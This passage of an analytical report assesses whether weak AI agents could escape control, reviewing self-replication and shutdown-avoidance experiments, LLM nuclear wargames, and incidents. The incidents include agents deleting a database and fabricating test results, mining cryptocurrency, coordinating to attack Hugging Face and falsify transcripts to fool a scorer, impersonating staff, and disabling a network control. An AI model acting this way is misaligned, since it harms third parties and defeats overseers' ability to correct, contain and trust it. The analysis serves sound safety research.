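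This makes the television boxes poorly suited to building the kind of population that METR feared. They are better suited to sustaining one that nobody can fully remove, because the boxes have no central server to switch off and their owners rarely update them. A botnet can also do damage even if any models on it run slowly. As TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic* notes, criminals used Kimwolf to flood targets with traffic. Such attacks require no language model. Zhou and Freeman warn that later replicators might break into data centres to grow faster, but their experiments did not demonstrate this, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

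### How fast such a population could grow

An ordinary worm takes seconds to copy itself to a new device. Zhou and Freeman estimate that Qwen3.5-9B, running at the speed of the television boxes, would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and that the 26-billion-parameter model would take 71 to 150 hours.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, even at the fastest of these speeds. This makes the danger sound more remote than it is, because the agents would work at the same time. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If the number of infected devices doubled every five days, it would grow from one to two million in 21 doublings, or 15 weeks, provided that nobody removed the agents from any device and they never ran short of targets.

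Those conditions are far from certain. Anthropic recommends, among other defences, that internet providers cut infected customers off from most of the internet until they clean their devices. According to TecnoAndroid, this method removed 92% of infections by the Mirai botnet within 14 days, or about 17% of the remaining infections each day. At that rate of removal, a population that would otherwise double every five days (15% growth a day) would shrink, but one that would otherwise double every three days (26% a day) would keep growing. Slow set-up is therefore a weakness, though better small models or faster devices could overcome it.

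The providers would first have to find the infected devices. That should be easier than finding ordinary malware, because a model's files take up several gigabytes and a model split across many devices sends constant traffic between them. Bailey thinks the right response is much like existing security work, such as patching flaws, isolating devices and using good passwords. He expects that rogue agents would also struggle against well-secured devices.

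### When a small model might manage alone

Zhou and Freeman projected that models with up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and that small replicators carrying their own parameters might be possible soon after. They extrapolated from small models' past gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability. Infobae reports that they call the index a rough indicator, and the outlet itself treats the projected date as approximate. It also points out that Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when open ones are seen as the danger, though it says this doesn't make the experiment false.

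Another rough calculation gives a slightly later date, about February 2027. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. A small model would reach that level within a year of that release if small models still catch up with the frontier as quickly as Epoch AI found in 2025. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have started to worry seriously around the summer of 2027. These dates are within about nine months of one another, and all concern models that anyone could download.

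Even if a small model reaches GLM-5.2's general ability on time, it would still have to get into password-protected devices. Zhou and Freeman describe their results as an upper bound because they left the administration port open, and they did not test how human defenders would respond.

### Instructed agents and missing defenders

The agents in these studies spread because researchers had told them to or had built them to, except in a side experiment by Pan and colleagues that belongs with the evidence on misbehaviour. Air and colleagues say they measured whether a model could replicate, not whether it would try. They also report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as the models became much more capable.

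A desperate government that expects air strikes on its data centres might order its AI agents to keep spare copies of themselves running on any machine they can reach. Qwen3.6-27B could probably carry out that order some of the time on poorly protected servers with suitable chips, and the copies might keep following it after the government surrendered.

The copies' survival would then depend on how soon somebody looked for them. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and compared this with the median of ten days that organisations take to detect an intrusion. The copies should be easier to detect than that median suggests, because a server that suddenly downloads a large model and runs its graphics processor at full load is more conspicuous than most intrusions. But somebody has to be watching the server to notice, and nobody has yet run the experiment with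 defenders trying to find the copies and shut them down.

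## Experiments on whether weaker models misbehave more

The replication studies mostly measured ability, so they reveal little about disposition, meaning how likely a system is to act against its instructions.

The invented model of incidents was based on the assumption that weak systems depart from their operators' wishes more often than strong ones, but there are arguments both ways. Weak systems are more likely to misread an order or forget a rule halfway through a task, while strong systems can think of more ways around a rule and are better at carrying them out.

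The experiments so far do not support a general rule that weaker models misbehave more. Which models misbehave most depends on the situation, and a model's training seems to matter at least as much as its ability.

### Copying without an order

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave agents control of a cluster, a group of linked computers that share work, and counted how many copies of themselves the agents made. They tested 21 model configurations, including some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The instructions never mentioned copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an earlier test of this kind, in which the agent had to decide for itself that heavy demand or a shortage of resources called for more copies.

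Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration ten times in each of two situations. In the first, an agent received too many requests from outside users and had to bring its response times back to normal, for which three running copies were enough. In the second, an automatic process was shutting down the agent's copies to free up resources, and the agent had to keep its service available. The right solution was to set up a separate installation that the process was not shutting down. In both situations, a run counted as overuse if the agent made more copies than the task needed.

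Under heavy load, 14 of the 21 configurations showed overuse in at least one run, and 11 did under the threat of shutdown. The table gives the share of runs with overuse for some of the configurations.

| Model | Heavy load | Threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 20% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
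| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 50% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Under heavy load, the open-weight models overused in 41% of their runs on average and the closed models in 17%. Under the threat of shutdown, the order reversed, with 19% for the open-weight models and 63% for the closed ones. The open-weight models were on the whole weaker, so the two tests support opposite conclusions about whether weaker models misbehave more.

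The zeros at the top of the table reflect a lack of ability rather than good behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B tried to add copies in all ten runs under heavy load and failed every time. Qwen-2.5-7B never made a copy in either test. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, overuse under heavy load rose with size, from no runs at 7 billion parameters to every run at 72 billion, largely because the bigger models could do what the small one could not. But small size alone doesn't prevent overuse, since the newer Qwen3-8B overused in half of its runs.

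Step-by-step reasoning, which usually makes a model more capable, reduced overuse. Without it, Qwen3-8B's overuse rate under heavy load rose from 50% to 70%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 80% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues read some of Qwen3-8B's reasoning and found that after adding one copy, the model checked whether that copy was working yet. Without reasoning, the model tended to add several more copies at once.

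Rare runs can also matter more than the average. GPT-4o overused in only one of its ten runs under heavy load, but it made 38 copies across all ten. The nine runs without overuse added at most two copies each, so the other run added at least 20.

These results are fairly weak evidence about misalignment. An agent that makes seven copies when three would do resembles an engineer who panics and orders too many servers. In the shutdown test, the operator had told the agent that its main mission was to keep the service available, so an agent that escaped to a new installation was doing its job, and Zhang and colleagues scored it as a success. Ten runs is also a small sample, so a model that never made too many copies in those runs could still do so up to about 30% of the time.

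### When the operator forbids it

A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing disobedience. They repeated the heavy-load task with four models, but told the agent it was not permitted to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. In a third version, they also warned the agent that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed. The table shows in how many of ten runs each agent copied itself.

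| Model | No ban | Ban | Ban and threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the ban completely, although they write that the Claude models did. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, copied itself in every run, but never made more copies than it needed. Under threat of shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in one more run than before. That could easily be chance, so the figures don't support their suggestion that the threat made it more willing to break rules.

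The two models that misbehaved most were an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and one of Anthropic's best models of mid-2025. Ability doesn't distinguish them from the models that mostly obeyed.

The order was also contradictory. The agent had to restore its service, and the obvious way to do that was to use more of the cluster. An engineer would have asked the boss which instruction took priority, but these agents had nobody to ask. Governments at war often give contradictory orders, and if they have removed their approval steps, an agent has no chance to point out the contradiction.

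### Training that makes a model worse

A government that downloads an open-weight model can change the model's disposition, perhaps unintentionally, by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it can teach a model about a particular army's equipment and methods. Sometimes it also causes what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

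*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three versions of one model, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports respectively. The researchers asked each version 168 questions on other subjects and collected eight answers to each question. The medical version gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial version 34.5% and the sports version 27.3%.

The researchers also took pairs of fixed answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the other. For all three versions, the probability shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of the ten pairs they had held back for checking. The medical version had written all the answers, so this result is less independent than it looks.

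The researchers wanted misaligned models to study, so these rates don't measure how often a government would produce one by accident. They also measured answers to questions, which may not reliably predict what an agent does with tools. Still, training on a single subject made the same starting model much worse. An army that fine-tunes a model on sabotage plans or interrogation records has more reason to worry about this than a company that fine-tunes one on its product manuals, and an army in a hurry is less likely to test the result.

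### Wrong aims and random errors

A model's failure rate doesn't show whether its failures are in the same direction. Suppose a government tells an agent to send ten lorries of fuel to a hospital every day. Agent A sends seven every day, while Agent B sends seven on half the days and thirteen on the others. If we square each day's error so that surpluses don't cancel out shortfalls, both agents have an average squared error of 9.

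Agent A's error is all bias, which is the distance between an agent's average result and the right one. Agent B sends exactly ten lorries on average, so it has no bias. Its error is all variance, which is the average squared distance of its results from their own average. For any agent,

average squared error = bias² + variance.

An agent C that sends five lorries on half of the days and nine on the others has some of each.

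| Agent | Lorries sent | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 every day | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 7 or 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 5 or 9 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Agent A might be diverting fuel to the army on purpose, while Agent B is just unreliable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) call the last column incoherence and use it to study how AI systems will fail as they improve. Failures will look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong aim if most of the error is bias, and more like industrial accidents if most of it is variance.

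Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more steps it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but it also held across repeated attempts at the same question, where the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent.

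Model size had a mixed effect. As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more coherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it consistently.

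Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a larger model can be more incoherent than a smaller one and still make less random error. Suppose a small model has an average squared error of 40, half of it variance, and a large model has an error of 10, 70% of it variance. The large model is more incoherent, but its variance is 7, compared with 20 for the small model, and its bias is smaller too. In the Qwen3 tests, larger models had lower total error at every level of difficulty.

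This suggests that a losing government's weak agent would fail often, and that on long and difficult tasks most of its failures would serve no consistent aim. That supports premise 3 about takeover, because an agent whose aims keep changing will not finish a plan with many steps. It supports the premise much less for a single disaster, which one error by an agent in command of a missile battery could cause.

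Averaging can reduce random error. When Hägele and colleagues combined several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so ten answers left about a tenth of it. They point out that this is impractical for real-world actions, which an agent usually can't undo and retry. A careful operator could still ask an agent for ten plans and compare them before approving one, but operators who have given up approval steps to save time won't do this.

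Bias is an unreliable sign of wrong aims. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry. But an agent determined to avoid shutdown might copy itself in one run and delete the shutdown command in another, so its actions would look inconsistent although its aim never changed. The tests also used tasks with clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, consistent error could come to dominate as the model improves. Orders can also set bad objectives, and "hold the city at any cost" is a worse objective than answering a chemistry question correctly.

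### Why the better-behaved model may be the greater danger

Even if weaker models misbehave more often, they might be less dangerous, because people trust better models with more. Suppose an army's old agent departs from its orders in one task out of 100, and a new agent does so in one out of 1,000. The army gives the old agent 1,000 routine tasks a year, so it departs from its orders ten times. The army trusts the new agent more and gives it 20,000 tasks a year, so it departs from its orders 20 times.

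The new agent's tasks also matter more, and it is more capable when it misbehaves. If 1% of the old agent's departures do serious harm and 10% of the new agent's do, the yearly number of serious incidents rises 20-fold, from 0.1 to 2, even though the new agent is better behaved. Officers who have seen it make very few mistakes may also stop checking its work, which would make the difference larger.

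Tests can lead operators to trust a model that doesn't deserve it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly as many copies as it needed in all ten runs under heavy load, but made too many in nine out of ten runs under the threat of shutdown. An operator who had run only the heavy-load test might reasonably have given the model more freedom.

This argument supports the view that weak AI limits the harm of reckless use, because it means weak models can misbehave often and still pose little danger. But it holds only if operators give weak models fewer permissions. A cautious army gives an agent control of its missile batteries only once it trusts the agent, if at all, but a government that expects to fall within weeks may give that control to whatever agent it has. The weak model then has the permissions of a trusted one and still misbehaves at its own, possibly higher,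 rate.

### Wargames with the models of 2023

Several researchers have put language models in charge of simulated countries, which is closer to the decisions a losing government might delegate. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each game, eight agents built on the same model each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict, and each model played ten games from each starting point.

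Rivera and colleagues gave every action a score, from −2 for a step that reduces tension to 60 for a nuclear attack, and averaged the daily totals for each country. The results below are for games that began without a conflict.

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 1.2 |
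| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% | 20.4 |

GPT-3.5 was clearly weaker than GPT-4 and escalated more than twice as much. Its average escalation score rose from about 10 at the start of the games to 26 at the end. In one game, a rival country had just acquired nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 decided to destroy them with a nuclear attack. Llama-2, the only open-weight model in the experiment, also used nuclear weapons occasionally. Its low score is probably misleading, since it took only about a third as many actions as GPT-4 and a larger share of them were violent.

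Scores did not consistently track ability. Claude 2.0 was no stronger than GPT-4, but its score was half as high. The most extreme behaviour came from GPT-4-Base, which lacked GPT-4's later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. It ordered about 20 nuclear attacks per game and explained one of them with "We have it! Let's use it." Training made a much larger difference here than the gap in ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

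This comparison exaggerates what would happen if a government removed a model's refusals. GPT-4-Base had never learned to follow instructions properly, so some of its attacks may have been more random than strategic, whereas a model that has lost only its refusals still follows instructions. Rivera and colleagues still found the result worrying, because people can strip safety training from a model fairly easily.

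The researchers could not explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved so differently, because OpenAI had not published enough about how it trained them. They present the experiment as a proof of concept. All five models are far less capable than those a government could download in 2026, so their exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested what an agent does when its country is about to lose, which none of those games did. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would do, without seeing the other's choice.

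At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (those intended for limited battlefield use) in 95% of the games. For each model, the next table gives the share of its games in which it reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
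| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Nine games had no stated deadline, while in the other twelve the leaders knew which turn the crisis would end on. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when it had a deadline. Without one, it usually stayed restrained while its opponents took its territory, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

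In one crisis with a limit of 12 turns, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won the game. This is the same pattern as gambling for resurrection, even though GPT-5.2 could not lose office or go to prison. Tests could miss this behavior, because a government that tried GPT-5.2 only in a slow crisis would have thought it almost too cautious.

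To represent technical failures or misunderstood orders, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one. Payne set the probability of these accidents at 5% to 15%. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but twice it chose either a wide nuclear campaign or a step just short of all-out war, and an accident escalated that choice to all-out war. In one case, it had described its strikes as controlled and strictly limited to military targets. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in a scenario about the fear of a first strike.

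In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, from a minor gesture to surrender. The most peaceful choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Nuclear threats rarely swayed opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

Claude's behaviour shows how a model can earn trust that it later abuses. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. It went further than it had announced in 70% of cases at medium escalation and 60% at high escalation. Its opponents could see this in their records of earlier turns but did not adjust.

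### Whether wargames predict real use

Payne's games don't show that weaker models escalate more. All three models he tested were strong, and he did not set out to compare weak and strong models. Claude Sonnet 4, the oldest, used tactical nuclear weapons in the largest share of its games, but it was the only model that never reached all-out war. Because each model came from a different company, we can't separate the effects of ability from those of training. A better test would run the same crises with older and newer models from one company, or with several sizes of an open-weight model.

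The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and gaining enough territory won the game. A model that accounted for this had good reason never to concede. Payne found it alarming that no model conceded, but a human player might also have refused if they cared only about winning and nobody they knew could die.

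The deadline may not fully explain GPT-5.2's change either. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as one about a regime's survival, so those games differed from the others in more than timing. He thinks the time limit was the main cause because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios, but he acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

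People seem to behave more cautiously than models in similar exercises. Rivera and colleagues write that human players tend to do more than the AI agents to reduce tension, and suggest that the models learned from writing on international relations that focuses on how conflicts escalate. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

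Even if the models would behave the same way in a real war, their escalation would not always be misalignment. A ruler who expects to die after a defeat may want an agent that threatens nuclear war on the last day. If the agent does what he wants, the danger to everyone else comes from him. The escalation is misalignment if the agent uses nuclear weapons when the ruler would have preferred to settle.

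The artificial parts of the games may resemble a desperate government's orders more than an ordinary army's. Payne's scenarios told some leaders that their opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeatedly cited this as its reason for pressing the attack. An agent working for a calm general staff would seldom be told this, but a besieged ruler might believe it and write it into the agent's instructions.

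## What agents with broad permissions have done in real use

AI agents have also caused trouble on real systems, sometimes for people who never agreed to take part in a test. These incidents involved both fairly weak models and the strongest of 2026, so they offer a rough check on premise 3, the claim that weak systems cannot escape control or cause a catastrophe. The weaker agents mostly damaged things they already had access to, while the stronger ones went after things nobody had given them.

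### A deleted database and other ordinary failures

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app by giving instructions to an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing. The agent deleted his entire live database during the freeze, as he complained in a post of 18 July reproduced by SFist (2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts.

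The agent then gave Lemkin fabricated test results and fake data, and told him that he could not undo the deletion, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered his data, as the software blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the recovery feature, including its coverage of databases.

The deletion was probably a malfunction, since it served no aim that anyone has identified. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, because nothing blocked the agent's commands. The agent's statement to Lemkin that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause, since a language model will usually offer a plausible explanation for its behaviour whether or not it is true. Its claim that recovery was impossible could have been an attempt to hide a mistake or a wrong guess. If Lemkin had believed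 it, he might have lost the data for good. A few days later Vanlightly came across a similar case, in which Google's Gemini command-line agent deleted the files of a man who was trying it out.

Personal agents built on OpenClaw often have wider access than Replit's agent did, because their owners connect them to email, chat and files. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Sahil and colleagues ran such agents in a live laboratory in early 2026 and tried to make them fail. In some of their case studies, agents followed instructions from people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information or wasted resources by looping. In another, someone impersonated the owner.

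The loops were malfunctions, while an agent that obeys a stranger is closer to the hijacked agents in CAISI's tests. Neither failure requires a clever agent. But the researchers set out to provoke them, so the study shows that these failures can happen but not how often they happen to ordinary owners.

A small model can also bother outsiders by accident. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it. The model was doing roughly what Anthropic had asked, though a person would have known to stop at that page, so this also looks more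 like an error than the pursuit of an unintended aim.

### Unrequested mining at Alibaba

Among weaker models, the case that looks most like misalignment occurred while Alibaba researchers were training an agent called ROME, as they report in *Let It Flow* (2025). They trained it partly on examples from stronger models, including Claude, so it was probably well behind the frontier.

One agent used some of the chips meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass Alibaba Cloud's firewall. The firewall had reported security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training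 runs. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

No task asked for or required any of this. The researchers nonetheless call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, which normally means that it was a step towards some goal. It is hard to see what goal mining served if it did not help with the tasks. ROME may have learned that extra resources are useful, or it may have happened to produce commands it had seen in its training data and repeated them because nothing in training discouraged it.

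This counts as misalignment under the definition used here, because the agent repeatedly did something its operators had not intended and rejected as soon as they noticed. The incident is much weaker evidence that ROME had a lasting plan to get rich or escape. Only Alibaba's researchers have described it first-hand.

The mining raised costs and created legal risk, but the researchers reported no worse damage. They learned of it from a firewall that monitored outgoing traffic, then built training examples to teach the agent safer behaviour. A government short of staff might have received the same alerts but had nobody to read them, or might have blamed enemy hackers and never checked its own agent.

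### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case with strong models began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started a set of tests on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on different models, including an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

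Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how AI agents came to attack Hugging Face. Some of the agents' tasks were impossible because the flaw specified in the task did not allow a break-in. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

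Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task. But they believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the text in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the text on the first evening.

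This was misalignment, because the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Some also researched how to alter their own transcripts, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

By cooperating, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One agent became a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Weaker agents might also make up for some of their lack of skill by cooperating, although the agents in this incident were among the most capable at the time.

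OpenAI apparently did not stop the attack while it was in progress. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why so many ended at once. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That article quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues mention this later compromise but did not investigate it.

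80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the attack on Hugging Face required an emergency response from the company's security team but did no major damage to its systems or customers. It adds that a more important target with weaker security, such as a hospital or bank, might have suffered far more.

### Fake identities in a British test

Unlike most accounts of incidents, AISI's *Incident Report* includes how many times nothing went wrong. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

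Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. If those five were weaker than Mythos 5, which seems likely, this is some evidence that weaker models are less prone to behave this way. However, the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused.

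In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team then noticed unusual traffic leaving the system and shut down all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had by then gone on for up to three days.

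In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. AISI also does not know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic found in its review that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had begun, even after the company told it that it was dealing with real developers.

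Strong models sometimes stop after getting in somewhere they shouldn't. In May 2026 the testing company Irregular was running a hacking exercise with Google's Gemini when a bug gave the agents internet access. Gemini guessed some passwords, found others in a public list and entered the systems of three real companies. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing* reports that, according to Google, the model stopped in all three cases. Gemini and Mythos 5 were both able to get into places they should not have entered, so the difference in what they did next was one of disposition rather than ability.

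### An order never to give up

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave about 40 agents an impossible task. They had to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. In its instructions, the company repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon with Google's built-in safeguards switched on, though Epoch AI did not verify which model they used.

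On 20 October the agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and private records. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy, along with a channel for writing to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that in three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages through the channel. In some messages they posed as Epoch AI employees or as auditors who needed the data.

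Trajectory Labs then moved the experiment to a local copy of the website. Some agents identified it as a copy, found the address of the real site and returned there. When the researchers blocked the addresses the agents had used, one agent switched to another address. When they blocked all direct connections, an agent read the site's public pages through an outside service.

By 26 October Epoch AI had agreed to further tests with internet access. In later tests without a network connection, the researchers added a fake control that supposedly kept the agents offline, and the agents disabled it in all three completed runs. Trajectory Labs suspended all such tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* confirms that the agents impersonated its staff and says they accessed no private data.

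Trajectory Labs provoked this behaviour and has admitted to flaws in its procedures, including starting without Epoch AI's consent. An agent that keeps going after its operator has ordered it never to give up is partly following orders. The return to the live site is better evidence of misalignment, because the researchers had moved the agents to a copy to keep them off the live one.

### The incidents side by side

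The table compares eight of these incidents in order of date.

| Incident | Model strength | Permissions | Safeguards | Damage | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent, July 2025 | Weak by 2026 standards | Live company database | An instruction to change nothing | Deleted the database | Owner restored the data |
| ROME, 2025 | Probably well behind the frontier | Running code on training servers | Isolation and a firewall | Diverted chips, higher costs | Firewall alerts led researchers to the agent |
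| OpenClaw agents, early 2026 | Mixed | Email, chat and files | Laboratory setting | Disclosed information, wasted resources | Study ended |
| Gemini at Irregular, May 2026 | Strong | Hacking test, with internet access by mistake | Faulty isolation | Entered three companies' systems | Model stopped |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Frontier | Hacking test, with a shared software store | Isolation that failed | Broke into Hugging Face | Many runs ended |
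| Claude Haiku 4.5, July 2026 | Small model | Random web pages | Nothing that blocked the form | One false tip to police | Police site marked it as spam |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI, July 2026 | Frontier | Hacking test, with open internet access | Misuse filters off, general security monitoring | No known real-world harm | Maintainer refused the code, AISI ended the runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon at Trajectory Labs, October 2026 | Frontier | Internet access | Developer's safeguards on, later network blocks | No private data accessed | Company suspended the tests |

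None of these agents caused a catastrophe, and stronger models did not clearly do more damage. Lemkin temporarily lost a whole database to one of the weakest agents in the table, while Epoch AI lost no private data to some of the strongest. Lemkin's agent did not have to break into anything because its permissions already gave it the access it needed to do this damage.

The main difference was that stronger agents were more persistent. The Replit agent stopped after doing its damage, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the open-source project and Epoch AI kept going for hours or days and tried new routes when the first ones failed. This evidence makes premise 3 look reasonable as a claim about escape, because the weaker agents mostly stayed inside the systems their operators had given them. ROME is a partial exception because it opened a way out, though its researchers did not report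 that it copied itself anywhere.

The table provides much less support for premise 3 when the danger is a single disaster. The Replit agent ignored a direct order and deleted the most valuable thing it could reach, and Lemkin recovered only because he could undo the deletion. If an agent made the same mistake with a dam or a missile battery, the damage could not be undone.

In several cases, the defence that worked was a third party's, not the agent operator's. A volunteer maintainer refused the malicious code, a police website discarded the false tip, and Epoch AI's own staff spotted the agents on its site. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring." He said that the incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had different causes but that nobody had been monitoring the agents.

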